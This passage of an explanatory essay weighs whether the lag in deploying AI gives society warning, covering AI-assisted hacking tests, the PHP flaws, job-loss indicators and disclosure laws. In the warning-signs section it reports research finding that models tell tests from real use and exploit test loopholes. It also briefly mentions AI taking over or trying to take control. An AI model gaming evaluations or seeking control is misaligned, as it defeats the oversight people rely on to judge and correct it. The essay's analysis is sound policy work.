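Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling rules out the strongest claims by economists that computing power must hold research back, because extra labour alone has already sped up progress so much. He still thinks computing power could plausibly become the bottleneck later. Some improvements may also work only in larger models, so researchers couldn't discover them until they had more chips. Davidson now expects AI to fully automate AI research sooner than he used to, but thinks an intelligence explosion,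 in which progress keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence, is far from inevitable.

Research also includes work that software can't easily check, such as designing evaluations, which models did badly in METR's November tests. Newsroom America reports that models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did in those tests. If choosing what to study becomes the slow step, faster programming will help less and less.

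Patel asked Christiano why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. A deployment lag would produce this pattern, because customers can't absorb new abilities as fast as developers create them. Progress that raises benchmark scores but does little for paying customers would produce it too. Distinguishing the two explanations would require following firms that have finished reorganising around AI and checking whether each new model raises their output.

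AI companies' internal use of their own models is the main reason not to infer slow AI progress from slow adoption elsewhere. Evidence from Anthropic suggests that a feedback loop, in which AI helps to develop better AI, is already working with almost no lag. It is much weaker evidence that the loop will continue to superintelligence.

### From research to factories

Even superintelligent software would start in a world with a limited number of machines. In 2025 Davidson and Rose Hadshar, also of Forethought, described how physical production might catch up in what they call an "industrial explosion". At first AI would direct human workers. A person with a headset could follow an AI's instructions for repairing a machine, so a factory could expand without waiting years to train technicians. Later, robots would build more robots and the factories that make them, perhaps doubling in number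 every year to begin with. Advanced nanotechnology might eventually shorten the doubling time to weeks or days.

This would avoid some of the delays that earlier machines faced. Robots that build their own factories could design them around robots from the start, as owners of new plants once did with electric motors. The main causes of delay would then be construction and the supply of metals, electricity and land.

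Humanoid robot production is starting from a low level. Makers will ship only about 50,000 in 2026, while the world has about 3.6 billion workers. If shipments doubled every year and no robots wore out, the total would match the number of workers in about 2042. If shipments doubled every three years, it would take until about 2068. Superintelligent AI might find a much faster way to build robots, but anyone who assumes this in a forecast has to explain which part of mining, manufacturing or construction it would speed up.

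In their dispute over takeoff speed, Yudkowsky pointed out that regulators in developed countries tend to make the same mistakes, while Christiano thought it improbable that every government would refuse permission to build. A single exception could be enough to pass Christiano's test. If a region with 1% of world output let AI and robots build freely and doubled its output every year, while the rest of the world grew at 3%, world output would more than double between the third and seventh years. Growth would reach 37% in the seventh year, with no one-year doubling yet. The economies that began with the other 99% of world output would have barely changed. This assumes that no AI became powerful enough to take over during those seven years.

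## Does the lag give society more warning, or less?

The protection a deployment lag offers depends on the kind of harm and how long people need to prepare for it. Seven years of rapid growth in one region would give other governments time to see what was happening. But a cyberattack needs no new factories and could come with much less notice.

### Is the warning long enough to use?

A warning helps only if it lasts longer than the preparations. The usable part is

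usable warning = (date of possible harm − date of recognition) − time needed to respond

The date of possible harm is the earliest date when somebody could use a capability to do large-scale damage, whether or not anyone does. Society has too little warning if people who start preparing on the day they recognise the capability would finish after that date.

Large web hosts seem to have fared well in October 2026, when fixes were released for several worrying bugs in PHP, a programming language that runs some 70% of websites. Researchers found the bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 another group used AI to help develop working attacks and told the foundation that maintains PHP. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) describes the months of confidential work that followed, which aimed to get fixes to the biggest hosts before the public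 release on 21 October.

If the confidential period lasted four months and a large host needed three to test and install the fixes, the host would have finished with a month to spare. The owner of a small website, who heard the news on 21 October, might have had two weeks before attackers worked out the flaws from the published fixes. If the owner needed six weeks to find someone to update the site, the warning would have come four weeks too late.

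An electricity company faces a harder problem. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by 1 December, two OpenAI models had broken into a much better defended network with no deliberately planted way in.

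Suppose a model that anyone can download matches them four months later, and the company needs 18 months to replace old software and separate its control systems from its office network. Possible harm comes 12 months after the April result, so the usable warning is minus six months. To be ready in time, the company would have had to start in October 2025, before any model had beaten even the weak network.

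That calculation assumes that the models could do the same to a real company. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the simulation had no security team watching, the models' cyber safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models a head start. If real defenders could hold off such attacks for another year, the company would finish with six months to spare.

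### The case that the lag helps

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between an AI ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. An ability that first needs a world-class computing cluster may run on a good laptop a couple of years later. During the buffer, people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

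Society could prepare for cyberattacks by training the companies that run power and water systems, building the newest models into defensive software, and planning how to recover from a large attack. To prepare for engineered diseases, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, and fund antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. Most of these measures would help even if the attackers used no AI.

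Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep a new capability private for longer, which delays possible harm. Researchers can forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, for instance by testing how much a model helps novices with biology, so that people recognize the danger sooner. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens.

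Toner was replying to a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from terrorists by controlling chips, securing model weights and building in safeguards. Toner sees a place for each measure, but argues that an indefinite ban on access would become more invasive and less effective as the computing power needed to build such models fell. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had similarly argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling how AI spreads gets harder as more developers become able to build it.

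Narayanan and Kapoor make a related case for resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that programs for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years, and that anyone could download them. Defenders used these programs too, often with better access to the systems they were testing. The change was still painful, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

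They also think the buffer is much shorter than Toner's couple of years. They say the best models are "at most a few months" ahead of publicly available ones, because developers sell access to their newest models and openly released models follow soon after. Part of the difference arises because Toner was comparing a computing cluster with a laptop. But a government that needs two years to pass a law and fund a programme can't do much in a few months, so it has to build its defences before anyone demonstrates the capability.

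A lag also lets people learn from small failures. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after a crash, when the company had only about 950 driverless cars, and other developers could study the crash before they expanded. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Companies can change exposed passwords before a more capable model, or a malicious user, finds them.

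This is good evidence that warnings can be useful, but it doesn't show that institutions will use them. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay concedes that American resilience policy has been underwhelming because it requires many agencies and legislators to cooperate. Restrictions on AI companies look attractive partly because the president can impose them alone. Toner is also pessimistic about adaptation if several threats arrive within a few years. She accepts that bad luck could still lead to catastrophic attacks, for example if a new technique suddenly made already released models much better at hacking. She doesn't apply the argument to AI systems that try to take control, since societies have no experience of adapting to that.

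### The case that it misleads

AI gains abilities quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. A long deployment lag makes the dilemma worse for any risk that shows up in the data only after wide use.

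Ordinary job and output figures are weak evidence of safety, because the lag would keep them ordinary for a while even if AI were about to become dangerous. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will become dangerous within two years. Suppose also that this year's employment figures have a 90% chance of looking ordinary if AI will become dangerous in that time, and a 98% chance if it won't. Ordinary figures should then lower the official's estimate only from 20% to 18.7%.

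A test of the capability itself can be much more informative. As an invented example, a model that is about to become dangerous might fail a hard test 20% of the time, and a harmless model 80% of the time. A failure should then lower the estimated chance that a model is about to become dangerous from 20% to about 6%. But Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. If dangerous models failed the test 60% of the time as a result, a failure would lower the estimate only to about 16%.

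Capabilities can also build up where outsiders can't see them, since developers use their own models for months before releasing them. Sometimes a developer tells the public early. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out a "Critical" cyber rating for its upcoming model Astra. A model gets this rating if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. The announcement came more than three months before the UK's test results, but it depended on OpenAI's own rules for assessing its models.

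Adoption could also happen quickly after a long delay. Suppose AI could already replace 5% of employees, but firms are waiting for a court to decide who pays for its mistakes. Steady adoption over 20 years would eliminate 0.25% of jobs a year. If all the firms instead adopted it within two years of a ruling, 2.5% of jobs would disappear each year, with no earlier job losses to serve as a warning.

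There is some historical support for this. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that since the mid-1980s, the United States has lost most of its routine jobs in and around recessions, even though the technology that replaced them improved continuously. Some of that pattern may have little to do with technology, because factories and building sites have many routine jobs and shed workers in any recession. Even a single decision can take years to have its full effect. After Medicare began paying for mammogram software, American clinics took much of the 2000s to adopt it.

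### Attackers and defenders

Criminals can use an unreliable system much sooner than a firm can. A hospital couldn't use a security agent that broke even one in every 100 systems it updated, but a failed attack usually wastes little more than computing time. The attacker also doesn't need the target's permission or a connection to its accounting software. The quickest successful run in the British test took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. At that price, an attack that worked only 1% of the time would cost $5,000 per success on average, and a gang that made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting in at least once.

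The newest models were far more reliable than that in tests. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the hardened network in all 12 attempts, so its true success rate there was above 78% with 95% confidence. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken in. According to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the speed of progress surprised even the AI Security Institute. A company that learns of new capabilities from the institute's reports will have even less time to prepare.

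Defenders have to work on systems that people are using. Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained in September why this slows them down. An attacker's software can detect when it has broken in, but defensive work often has no clear sign of success. A bad patch can cause the outage it was meant to prevent, so a person has to weigh each change and answer for it. Chismon suggested starting with low-risk uses of AI, such as summarising reports about threats, and judging other uses by how much damage they could do and how easy they would be to reverse.

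Bloomberg ran into the same obstacle when software owners went at least two months without accepting or rejecting many of its AI-written updates. Security patches are more urgent, but there are many more of them. Developers of Linux, the operating system on most web servers, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month this autumn, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Someone still has to install those patches on each organisation's machines.

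The PHP flaws are a real test of how quickly attackers and defenders act. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attack attempts began on 17 October, four days before the public fixes, and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. By 22 October, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts. German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attempts, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026).

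Later that month, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported successful attacks but no mass exploitation. Whittaker credits the months of secrecy, but also luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Millions of websites and servers were still unpatched at the end of October. A flaw easier to exploit could have done great damage in the same few weeks.

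Attackers also have a deployment lag, though a short one. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. By late September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

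Attackers' use of AI became noticeable roughly five months after April, when a model first beat the weak test network. That starting point is debatable, because many attackers used cheap open models, or bought access to other models from illegal resellers, and combined them with existing hacking software. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. It is mildly reassuring that ordinary precautions still work against such attacks, but organisations had years to take those precautions and didn't.

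Defenders may eventually catch up. A commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI compares today's AI with the automated hacking tools of the 2000s, which caused alarm until security teams adopted them for their own routine testing. On this view, the most dangerous period is after attackers adopt a tool and before defenders do. If attackers took five months to adopt it and an electricity company took 18, that period would last 13 months.

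### Does the lag protect jobs?

The lag protects workers more than it protects the owners of computer networks. A model can't replace a clerk until the clerk's employer has done the integration work, and every other employer has to do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this contrast, and rely on slow diffusion in their argument about jobs but not in their argument about misuse.

At the speed estimated earlier from Census Bureau surveys, AI takes nearly nine years to spread from 10% to 90% of American firms. Suppose large job losses begin four years after adoption passes 10%, and a government needs three years to expand unemployment insurance and retraining. It would be ready a year early if it started when adoption passed 10%, but three years late if it waited until losses appeared in the employment figures.

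*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that security measures respond to what AI can do, while measures for workers can wait for observed effects such as displacement. Waiting is sensible if job losses build up gradually, but risky if firms adopt AI quickly. A government can reduce that risk by passing a law in advance that automatically extends benefits when unemployment rises, so that workers get help within weeks.

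National figures can also hide losses for particular groups. If firms mostly stop hiring, as British executives expect, experienced workers keep their jobs and young people struggle to find a first one. The unemployment rate could rise four years too late to warn someone who is about to choose an accounting degree.

### Which signs come first?

The earliest indicators are usually visible to the fewest people. The timings below are rough judgments, because nobody has tracked all six indicators through a full wave of adoption.

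| Indicator | When it is likely to move | Who can see it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use inside developers | Months before a model's release | The developer and any outsiders it admits | Developers largely choose what to reveal |
| Capability tests | Shortly before or after release | Developers and testers, then the public | Models may behave differently in tests |
| Agent permissions | When firms begin to trust agents with real work | Each firm and some of its software suppliers | Firms rarely publish them |
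| Integration prices | Before small firms can afford to adopt | Buyers and installers | Every installation is different |
| Adoption share | Months to years after release | Statistical agencies, then the public | Light and heavy use count the same |
| Employment | Usually years after release | Everyone | Many other causes affect it |

Only the first two are early enough to help against cyberattacks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls the automation of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability. It suggests that planners should revise any assumption of slow progress if agents complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. In METR's tests, the best models complete tasks of about a week 50% of the time, so the first trigger could be only a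 few doublings in task length away.

Permissions and prices may be the most useful warning signs for jobs, but they are also the hardest to find out. A bank that lets an agent approve payments of up to $1,000 still needs staff for the rest. If it raises the limit to $50,000, it has probably decided that it can do without many of the people who check payments. If the cost of installing the invoice agent described earlier fell from $60,000 to $10,000, the smaller firm would recover it in five months instead of 2.5 years, and thousands of similar firms would suddenly have reason to buy. A statistical agency could ask about permissions and prices in an ordinary business survey.

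### What developers have to disclose

Most disclosure is still voluntary. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing the risks of advanced models in 2025, and say that a few jurisdictions are starting to turn some of these practices into law.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, partly covers the first two indicators. Developers that build the most advanced models and have revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and summarise the results when they release a new model. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger.

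The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, evaluate the models and report serious incidents. Since 2025, New York State has asked employers to say in their legal notices of mass layoffs whether automation was a reason. None of these rules covers integration prices or the permissions that firms give to agents.

They also don't require a developer to publish how much of its research AI does. If only one company revealed this, it might help its competitors or attract regulators, so *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes that developers agree on a common way to measure it. Under the California law, the public can't see the reports on internal use, but it will get an anonymised summary of safety incidents once a year, starting in 2027.
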